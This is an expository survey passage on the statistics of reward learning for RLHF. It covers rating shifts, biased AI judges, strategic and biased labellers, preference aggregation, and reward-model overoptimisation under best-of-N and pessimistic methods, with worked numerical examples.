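Some teams collect numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Raters may then score every response to a difficult prompt lower, regardless of quality. Such a shift cancels in Bradley-Terry comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. A team with ratings can also cancel it by fitting the reward to differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is worthwhile, assuming that the average rating is a learnable reward plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt.

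Differencing removes the error from that term, but it also discards information. In one of their examples, a team rates 1,000 responses to one prompt, and ten of them cite a source. The model assumes that an ordinary response has reward $\theta$ and a response with a source has $2\theta$, so $\theta$ is also the value of citing a source. If the ratings have a noise standard deviation of 1, fitting them directly estimates $\theta$ with a standard error of 0.03, because all 1,000 ratings help. Fitting differences gives a standard error of 0.32, because only comparisons between the ten responses with a source and the rest are informative.

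If raters score everything on this prompt higher by $b$, the direct estimate is too high by about $0.98b$, and collecting more ratings does not reduce this error. Differencing is therefore better if $b$ is larger than about 0.32 and worse if it is smaller. The direct method is precise because it assumes that citing a source is worth exactly as much as an ordinary response, and a prompt-specific shift breaks that assumption.

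Lee and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to representations of language model responses, using 800 training prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, differencing lowered regret for all three. At 512 responses per prompt, it lowered regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With few responses per prompt, it had no consistent advantage. Because the ratings came from reward models, the experiment provides little evidence about how much human raters shift from prompt to prompt.

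A team with several ratings per prompt can check for shifts by fitting the reward both ways. If the two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, a prompt-specific shift is one likely explanation. Neither differencing nor comparisons protect against a bias that depends on the response, such as a preference for long answers.

### Judges with biases of their own

Such biases are especially concerning when the labels come from AI judges, which are much cheaper than people. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* why calibrating a judge against trusted human labels may not be enough of a safeguard once a team selects which pairs to label. If a judge is calibrated, then across all the pairs where it gives the first response a 60% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 60% of the time.

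Suppose a judge assigns every pair a 60% chance that people prefer the first response. People actually prefer it 70% of the time on factual questions and 50% of the time on creative ones. If half the reference pairs are of each kind, the judge is calibrated. But a design that favours close calls might select 90% creative pairs. People would then prefer the first response in only 52% of the selected pairs, and the judge's predictions would be eight percentage points too high on average.

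To describe this in general, let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability minus the human one for comparison $z$, and let $x(z)$ be the difference in features. Let $\omega(z)$ be the number of times more common $z$ is among the selected comparisons than in the reference data. A team that treats the judge's labels as human ones recovers the human reward only if the average of $\delta(z)x(z)$ over the selected comparisons is zero. That average is

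$$b_{\text{selected}}=b_{\text{reference}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[(\omega(z)-1)\,\delta(z)\,x(z)\big].$$

Reference data can show the team only the first term on the right. The other term comes from the selection, and a more aggressive design can increase it.

Du and colleagues therefore include the bias in the statistical model. Human labels depend on $\theta^\top x$ as before, while the judge's log-odds are $\theta^\top x+a^\top w$. The features $w$ describe what sways the judge but not people, such as length or the order of the responses, and the team has to estimate the weights $a$ along with $\theta$. The information matrix for both sets of weights has four blocks:

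$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&C\\C^\top&D\end{pmatrix}.$$

Block $A$ is the information about the reward if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias if the reward were known, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. Near the truth, an error of $h$ in the reward weights and $b$ in the bias weights lowers the expected log-likelihood by about

$$\tfrac12\big(h^\top Ah+2h^\top Cb+b^\top Db\big).$$

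The larger this drop, the more clearly the labels rule out the error. But the fit is free to choose $b$, and some choices partly compensate for $h$. The drop is smallest at $b=-D^{-1}C^\top h$. Substituting this value leaves

$$\tfrac12\,h^\top\big(A-CD^{-1}C^\top\big)h,$$

so the effective information about the reward is $A-CD^{-1}C^\top$.

Suppose the only reward feature is accuracy and the only bias is towards length, with $A=D=1$ and $C=0.9$. In the selected pairs, the more accurate response is then usually also the longer one. The effective information is $1-0.81=0.19$. A team that calculated its standard error from $A$ alone would report 1, but the correct figure is $1/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2.3. The team would need more than five times as many labels to reach the precision it reported. If a human label carries as much information as a judge's label would without the bias, 19 human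 labels provide as much information as 100 of these judge labels.

Leaving length out of the model would make the small standard error look right again, but the estimated value of accuracy would absorb about 90% of the judge's preference for length. Du and colleagues measured the effect of such an omission in a simulation with 3,840 judge labels and 3,840 human labels. People were indifferent between the responses, while the judge chose the first response 60% of the time. The table shows the policy's regret multiplied by the number of judge labels.

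| Bias features in the model | Predicted regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 27.56 |
| Preference for the first response (correct) | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| The correct feature and an unnecessary one | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Enough to imitate every reward feature | 4.00 | 4.02 |

The model without a bias feature had the lowest guaranteed bound on regret but by far the highest actual regret. In the bottom row, the judge's labels provide information only about the sum of reward and bias, so the reward estimate depends entirely on the human labels. Ignoring the bias therefore led to almost seven times as much regret as discarding every judge label.

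The same calculation changes which comparisons a team should select. In one of the paper's constructions, each label on one type of comparison carries four times as much information about the reward as a label on the other. A design that ignores the bias puts every judge label on the more informative type. With only that type, reward and bias always change together, so the judge's labels add nothing to the human ones. The best design puts a third of the judge labels on the other type. With equal numbers of human and judge labels, its regret is less than half that of the design that ignores the bias.

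Du and colleagues construct an estimator and prove that, in large samples, no other estimator has lower worst-case regret over small changes in the reward and bias weights. The guarantee assumes that $w$ contains every bias that matters. They tested the design on 49,635 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with stored labels from 17 AI judges. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The design's mean regret was 29.1% lower than that of the same criterion without the adjustment for bias.

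Regret here is measured against a reward fitted to other human labels, since nobody knows the true reward. Prediction of individual human choices improved only from 58.21% to 58.27%. The advantage over a D-optimal design was smaller, at 18.9%, and disappeared when both budgets were large. The squared overlap between reward and bias, which is 0.81 in the length example, ranged from 0.46 to 0.96 across the judges. At 0.96, the correct standard error in the worst direction is five times the one that ignores the bias.

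The budgets also leave out 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, which Du and colleagues used to learn the features of the reward and the bias. That is more than sixteen times the largest human budget in the test. Without enough such data, adjusting for bias can make the results worse. In a simulation with a quarter as many historical comparisons as new judge labels, the design that ignored bias did better. The two designs did about equally well when there were as many historical comparisons as new judge labels, and the adjusted design did better when there were twice as many. A team can detect a judge's bias only by having people label some of the same kinds of comparisons, and it needs many of those labels before it can design around the bias.

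### A rare bias that labels cannot reveal

Human labels can also be systematically wrong on a small share of prompts, for instance where a confident but mistaken answer sounds better than a correct one. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, considers two possible worlds that differ only on a share $\alpha$ of the prompts. On these hard prompts, the better response in one world is the worse response in the other. The probability of each label differs from one half by only a small amount $\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be the average reward lost by using the policy that is best in the wrong world. For any way of choosing $n$ queries, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

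$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp(-n\alpha\kappa),\qquad \kappa=4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

Here $n\alpha$ is the expected number of queries on hard prompts, and $\kappa$ measures how much evidence each such query provides about which world is real.

If 1% of prompts are hard and $\varepsilon=0.05$, then $\kappa$ is about 0.020 and $1/(\alpha\kappa)$ is about 4,980. The lower bound falls by a factor of 2.7 with every 4,980 queries, and drops below 1% of $\gamma$ after about 16,000. If something could flag the hard prompts, a majority vote over about 920 labels on them would guarantee a loss below 1% of $\gamma$. Finding 920 such prompts would still require screening about 92,000.

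These numbers are too optimistic when labellers are systematically biased. The proof assumes that labellers choose a particular response 55% of the time in one world and 45% in the other, so they lean towards the better response in both. In the setting that Gaikwad describes, they lean towards the better response in one world and the worse one in the other. Since the better response differs between the worlds, labellers choose the same response 55% of the time in both. The labels then have exactly the same distribution, so a team can't distinguish the worlds, however many labels it collects. With two responses per prompt and equal stakes in both worlds, the worst-case loss can never fall below $\gamma/2$, which a team could achieve by tossing a coin.

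Held-out accuracy does not help either, because the held-out labels have the same bias. If labellers lean the wrong way on hard prompts, a reward model that has learned their bias agrees with 55% of the labels on those prompts, while a correct one agrees with 45%. If 1% of prompts are hard, the biased model's overall held-out accuracy is 0.1 percentage points higher because of them.

The team needs evidence from outside the labelling process, such as expert checks of answers against the facts. A random audit needs about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of including even one hard prompt. It is much more efficient for the experts to start with the kinds of prompt where they expect ordinary labellers to make mistakes, but this only finds problems someone has thought of.

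### Labellers who want a particular outcome

Labellers who know that their answers will influence a model may answer strategically. Suppose ten labellers each have a weight for how much they like humour, and the team trains the policy to follow the average. Nine have a weight of 0.1 and one has −0.5, so the average is 0.04 and the policy becomes more humorous. If the tenth labeller answers as if their weight were −1, the average falls to −0.01 and the policy becomes less humorous, against the wishes of the other nine.

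The exaggeration is hard to notice. When two responses differ by one unit of humour, an honest labeller with a weight of −0.5 chooses the more serious one 62% of the time. The strategic labeller does so 73% of the time, just as an honest labeller with a stronger preference would. The strategic labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so testing whether the labels fit that model cannot detect the exaggeration.

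Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one strategic labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. Without further assumptions, this property is very expensive. With $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method has a worst-case loss in average reward of at least

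$$\frac{k-1}{k},$$

however many labels it receives, and the average reward may be only $1/k$ of the best achievable. For ten labellers, that is a tenth.

The proof treats the choice of a policy as an election in which the labellers vote. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeller can be very bad for the other $k-1$, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

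Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the average features a policy can produce form a box, so a policy can have more or less of each feature without changing the others. They can then take the median of the labellers' weights for each feature separately. In the humour example, the median is 0.1 whether or not the tenth labeller exaggerates. The assumption fails if the features cannot be varied independently. Stanford's *Aggregation* gives the example of a very helpful response, which may necessarily involve some risk of harm.

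Because the team only has estimates of the weights, the method also considers every median that is consistent with the labellers' confidence regions and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Up to logarithmic factors, the most that labeller $i$ can gain by misreporting is then of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels per person and $\kappa_i$ measures how well that person's comparisons cover everything that any policy might do. Ordinary bounds for cautious methods require coverage only of what the best policy does. The loss in average reward is at most of order

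$$\sqrt{d/k}+\kappa^*k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^*$ is the corresponding measure for the best policy alone, taken for the labeller with the worst coverage. Going from ten labellers to a hundred cuts the first term by about two thirds. It also multiplies the second by ten, unless each person provides a hundred times as many labels.

A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If six labellers have a weight of 0.1 for humour and four have a weight of −1, the median is positive but the average is −0.34. The policy becomes more humorous even though the average labeller would be better off with less humour. In a larger group with the same proportions, the loss would be just as large. The loss can therefore shrink as $k$ grows only if the median and average weights approach each other, and a team would have to defend this additional assumption about labellers.

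Labels can be misleading even when labellers aren't acting strategically. Stanford lists habit, fatigue and context as other reasons why choices may not reveal preferences, and notes that doctors' prescribing patterns change as they tire during the day. A team can detect such problems by repeating some comparisons early and late in a session, but this would not expose a strategic labeller who consistently answers as if they had different preferences.

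### One reward for people who disagree

Even if every labeller is honest and follows the Bradley-Terry model, a single reward may describe none of them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say the reward represents a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's comparisons. They ask whether a policy that serves this user also gives real users high average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\beta$ again measures consistency.

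With $\beta=5$, consider two populations:

- Every user prefers A to B by 0.04.
- Three quarters of the users prefer A by 0.2, and the rest prefer B by 1.

In both populations, A wins 55% of comparisons. If each user labels one pair, the two datasets look the same, and both produce a reward for A that is 0.20 higher than B's. Yet in the divided population, B's average utility is 0.10 higher than A's. The minority's strong preference for B has little influence because the most a user can do is choose B almost every time. More users would not help, because one comparison per user does not contain the missing information.

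Asking each user to compare the same pair twice could distinguish the two populations. If the two answers are independent, they agree 50.5% of the time in the uniform population and 70% of the time in the divided one. But people may remember and repeat their first answer, in which case the two answers always agree in both populations. Gölz and colleagues make no assumption about how a user's answers are related, so their results allow for this.

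They measure the harm by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the chosen policy. With one comparison per user and unlimited users, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For $\beta=5$ the bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the average utility they could have had. The bound gets worse when users are more consistent, because their choices then reveal little about how strong their preferences are.

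Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda score, which is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The choice therefore depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If the three are equally common, B has the highest score, but if C makes up less than a seventh of the pool, A does. Stanford points out that labelling pipelines often oversample certain kinds of response, such as longer ones, which changes the voting rule without anyone deciding to change it.

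When $\beta$ is large, the worst-case distortion of this rule is at least about $\beta$, twice the lowest possible. Nash learning from human feedback does not use a single reward. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons, which is a minimax solution to a two-player game. Gölz and colleagues prove that for large $\beta$ its distortion is about $\beta/2$, the lowest possible, and that this remains true when the policy has to stay close to a reference model.

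RLHF does much worse under that restriction, even compared with the best policy that is equally close to the reference model. Its worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially with $\beta$, and can be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

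## What optimisation does to a guarantee about the reward model

Even if all labellers are honest and share one reward, a bound on the reward model's error covers only responses like those in the data. Training then shifts the policy towards responses with high learned rewards, including those that the reward model overrates.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of the reference policy's responses. The other 0.1% contain an invented citation that makes them worthless, but the reward model scores them 1, higher than any other response. Only about one random pair in 500 contains such a response, so the flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A policy that maximises the learned reward without any penalty would still produce only responses with invented citations.

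### Changing the distribution

For a single prompt, let $\Delta(y)=|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|$ be the reward model's error on response $y$, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average of $\Delta^2$ over responses from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To find the average error under another policy $\pi$, we can reweight the reference policy's responses and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\Delta(y)\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

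The reweighting is called a change of measure. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage with $C^\pi$, which equals 1 for the reference policy and increases as coverage gets worse. For a policy that produces only the flawed responses, $C^\pi$ is 1,000. Since $\varepsilon=\sqrt{0.001}\approx 0.032$, the bound on that policy's average error is 1, which equals its actual error. Tightening the inequality requires an assumption about where the errors are.

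The same step gives a bound on regret. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward and $\pi^*$ is the policy we would like to have, then $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a learned reward as $\pi^*$, so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]\ \le\ \varepsilon\big(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\big),$$

where $J$ is the average true reward. Held-out accuracy provides information about $\varepsilon$ at best. The coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ depends on how often the reference policy already gives good responses, while $C^{\hat\pi}$ depends on where training takes the policy.

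Small errors in the reward can also have large effects on the policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimising a misspecified reward can make the policy jump discontinuously. If two responses are equally common before optimisation and get rewards of 0.80 and 0.79 from the reward model, lowering the first reward by 0.02 makes a policy optimised without a KL penalty switch completely from the first response to the second. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the first response's share would fall only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

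Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance better in some settings than in others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on another explained more than 60%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict performance in best-of-N sampling. In RLHF, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

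The type of error matters too. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) found that a generative reward model's accuracy correlated only weakly with RLHF results, and that a measure that also assesses the model's stated reasons correlated far better. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is predict the policy's performance better than other accuracy measures, but robust evaluation remains an open problem.

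### The best of a thousand responses

Best-of-N sampling shows how quickly selection can amplify a rare flaw. If a share $p$ of responses have the flaw and the reward model always scores them highest, best-of-N avoids the flaw only when all N samples are free of it. It therefore returns a flawed response with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N\ \le\ Np.$$

With $p=0.1\%$, the probability is 1% for $N=10$, 9.5% for $N=100$ and 63% for $N=1{,}000$.

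The limit $Np$ holds for every reward model, however bad, because the returned response is always one of the N samples. Best-of-4, for example, can at most quadruple the rate of any kind of response. This worst-case guarantee doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, linear features or honest labellers, but it does require a base rate, which a team would have to establish by testing. To guarantee that the flaw stays below 1% of outputs with $N=1{,}000$, its base rate would have to be below one in 100,000.

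A limit on KL divergence protects much less well against rare flaws. The divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 nats for $N=1{,}000$ (using natural logarithms). If a flaw has a base rate of one in 100,000, a policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats could produce it in 57% of its responses, compared with at most 1% for best-of-1,000. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response thousands of times more common adds only a few nats to the divergence.

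When all scores differ, the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$, so the bound on the average error is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/2}$. For the invented citations and $N=1{,}000$, this gives 0.71, close to the actual average error of 0.63.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons and then optimised against the proxies. The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

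$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning (RL), that factor is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$. In their RL experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold reward at a given divergence.

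Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, selecting responses for a high proxy score raises the gold reward by half as much as the proxy reward, however far selection goes.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how best-of-N can get worse when responses are either correct or incorrect. Suppose the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones are more spread out, a small N helps, but accuracy falls towards zero as N grows. The highest incorrect score catches up at roughly $N^\star$ samples, where

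$$\log N^\star=\frac12\Big(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\Big)^2.$$

This approximation tends to put the crossing too early. The table compares it with a direct calculation for a policy that is correct half the time. Correct responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | Pairwise accuracy | N at crossing, formula | N at crossing, direct calculation |
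|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 | 54 |
| 1.3 | 73% | 260 | 2,800 |
| 1.2 | 74% | 270,000 | 4 million |

The number of samples a team could safely draw varies greatly between the rows, even though pairwise accuracy hardly changes. Yano and colleagues propose estimating the two distributions from unlabelled scores and stopping sampling before the crossing. Their method assumes that the group with the higher mean is the correct one. A team that doubts its reward model would have to check that assumption.

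More preference data should allow more optimisation, but perhaps not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has a KL budget of $K$ and access to $M$ comparisons, its average gain in true reward is at most

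$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is now the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ has a short proof. For any $t>0$, a standard inequality for KL divergence limits the gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and this is smallest, at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, when $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The other part holds because labels can only help a policy choose among the responses they mention, of which there are at most $2M$.

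If every response is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Since the rewards are drawn from a distribution, this is a Bayesian result about averages. It describes how much a policy can gain, but gives no lower limit on the true reward of a policy that is optimised too far.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$ for the smallest proxy). A fit to $\log M$ was almost as good (0.990), and a fit to $\sqrt M$ was much worse (0.803). The pattern remained when random noise changed about a third of the labels. These experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, measure how well one reward model can stand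 in for another, and the gold model may share some of the proxies' errors.

### When best-of-N is optimal

Huang and colleagues study methods that draw responses from the reference policy and score them with an imperfect reward model. They prove that when the coverage coefficient $C$ is at least 16, every such method has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$ in some case, however many responses it samples.

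For best-of-N, up to constants and logarithms, they prove that the regret is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first term falls with N because a good response is more likely to be among the samples. The second rises because an overrated response is too. With $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and leaving out the constants and logarithms, the sum is 0.30 at $N=100$, 0.24 at $N=250$ and 1.0 at $N=10{,}000$, where the bound is vacuous. The best possible bound, $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, would be 0.045.

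Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, so the rise is not just an artefact of the proof. They also show that even with the best N, the regret can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for an optimal method.

A stricter measure of coverage is $C_\infty$, the largest factor by which any response is more likely under $\pi^*$ than under the reference policy. Best-of-N does achieve the optimal rate when $C_\infty$ is not much larger than $C$, and the team then needs only about $C_\infty\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples. But $C_\infty$ can be far larger than $C$. For example, if $\pi^*$ gives a response 0.1% of the time that the reference policy gives one time in a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, then $C$ is about 2 but $C_\infty$ is 1,000.

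Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies pessimism, which means giving less credit to high learned rewards where the reward model may be wrong. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\frac{\tau}{2}\,(C^\pi-1),$$

so it penalises the coefficient that appears in the change of measure. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\tau},\,0\Big\},$$

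with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. To sample from this policy, the algorithm first estimates $\lambda$ from N responses. It then goes through a set of N sampled responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, returning the first one it accepts.

Under the pessimistic rule, the multiplier grows linearly with the learned reward, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Suppose the sound responses in the citation example all have a reward of 0.5. With $\tau=0.05$, the pessimistic policy invents a citation in 1.1% of its responses, and the KL-penalised policy does so in 96%. The two penalties are on different scales, so using the same $\tau$ does not make the policies equally cautious. But halving $\tau$ roughly doubles the multiplier for flawed responses under the pessimistic rule and squares it under the KL penalty.

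For a suitable $\tau$, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which matches the lower bound. For a fixed $\tau$, this kind of guarantee still holds as N grows. However, the algorithm can't distinguish a rare overrated response from a rare excellent one. If the 0.1% of responses with a score of 1 really were that good, the policy would still return them only 1.1% of the time. Choosing the best $\tau$ requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$.

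Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, where they could check the answers. The table gives some of their results for the language model Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method used the best tested value of $\tau$.

| Task and reward model | Change in accuracy, best-of-N | Change in accuracy, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
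| GSM8K, ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MATH, LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| MATH, ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model, but in many comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned $\tau$ but not N. They suspect that these tasks suit best-of-N, since each answer is either right or wrong, which makes the two kinds of coverage coincide.

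### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A more general form of pessimism starts with a set $\mathcal U$ of plausible rewards and trains the policy to maximise its lowest average reward over the set. Call that lowest value $L(\pi)$. If the true reward is in $\mathcal U$, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi^*)\ =\ J(\pi^*)-\big(J(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)\big).$$

The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the plausible rewards could lower the value of the good policy $\pi^*$. This bound does not depend on how well the data cover the trained policy, which is the main theoretical argument for pessimism. It is also why Zhu and colleagues could prove that a pessimistic policy succeeds in some cases where one based on plain maximum likelihood fails.

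In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that training for the worst-case value is too cautious. They propose minimising the largest regret instead, which applies Savage's minimax regret rule to policy training.

For one prompt, their set contains every reward whose errors add up to at most $\delta$ across all responses. Writing $\pi_i$ and $\hat r_i$ for the probability and learned reward of response $i$, the two criteria are

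$$\text{worst-case value: }\ \sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,\qquad \text{worst-case regret: }\ \delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The first penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, while the second also depends on which responses score highly. Suppose responses A, B and C have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta=0.5$.

| Policy | Shares of A, B, C | Learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
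|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest learned reward | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The policy with the best worst-case value has a larger worst-case regret than the policy chosen by treating the learned reward as correct, because it gives up too much reward if A is as good as it seems or better. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-based policy has at least as high a true reward as the value-based one whenever the learned reward ranks all responses correctly.

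That condition fails when the response with the highest score is the overrated one. If A's true reward is only 0.5, the regret-based policy earns 0.59 and the value-based policy earns 0.65. A team that wants protection against invented citations might therefore prefer the value-based criterion, which Wang and colleagues consider too pessimistic.

In language model training, the regret criterion becomes a bonus for sampled responses that score highly but have a low probability under the current policy. The test used a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a proxy reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs, and five runs per method. The highest gold reward during training was 1.43 for the full method, 1.27 for GRPO (a standard RL algorithm), and 0.79 for the worst-case value method.

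A simpler version of the regret method peaked at 1.17, below GRPO, so the advantage depends on how the method estimates the bonus and adjusts $\delta$. Reaching these peaks also requires someone to monitor the gold reward and stop training at the right moment. At the full method's peak, the proxy reward had risen by 2.53, which still overstated the improvement in gold reward by 1.10.

The peak came at a KL divergence of 32.5 nats. The coverage coefficient is always at least the exponential of the KL divergence, so the change-of-measure bound on the average error at that point is at least 11 million times $\varepsilon$. Policies can improve this far from the reference policy, but a bound based only on the average squared error under the reference policy can't establish this.

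### The size of the uncertainty set

All of these guarantees require the set to contain the true reward. If $\delta$ is too small, the worst case leaves out the reward model's actual error. If $\delta$ is very large, the regret-based policy approaches a uniform choice among all responses, which for a language model would mean all possible strings of text.

Wang and colleagues get a starting value for $\delta$ by scoring a pilot sample with the proxy and a stronger reward model and measuring the gap. They then increase it in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, because for every $\lambda>0$,

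$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta]\ \le\ \frac1\lambda\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda\Delta}\big]\Big).$$

The last term depends on rare large errors under the reference policy, which a small pilot sample will probably miss. A pilot of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no invented citation. Wang and colleagues treat this term as a constant and tune the rate of increase using the stronger model's scores. A team with no reward model stronger than the one it is training with would need human judgements instead.

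Another approach is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula. They let an opponent choose a less favourable distribution of rewards for a response, at a cost of $\tau$ per nat of KL divergence from the distribution $q$ that the ensemble suggests. The resulting score is

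$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

This approaches the mean of the scores as $\tau$ grows and the lowest score as $\tau$ approaches 0. If $q$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, it equals $\mu - s^2/(2\tau)$, the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0.

| Rule | Combined score |
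|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 |
| Formula with $\tau=1$ | 0.70 |
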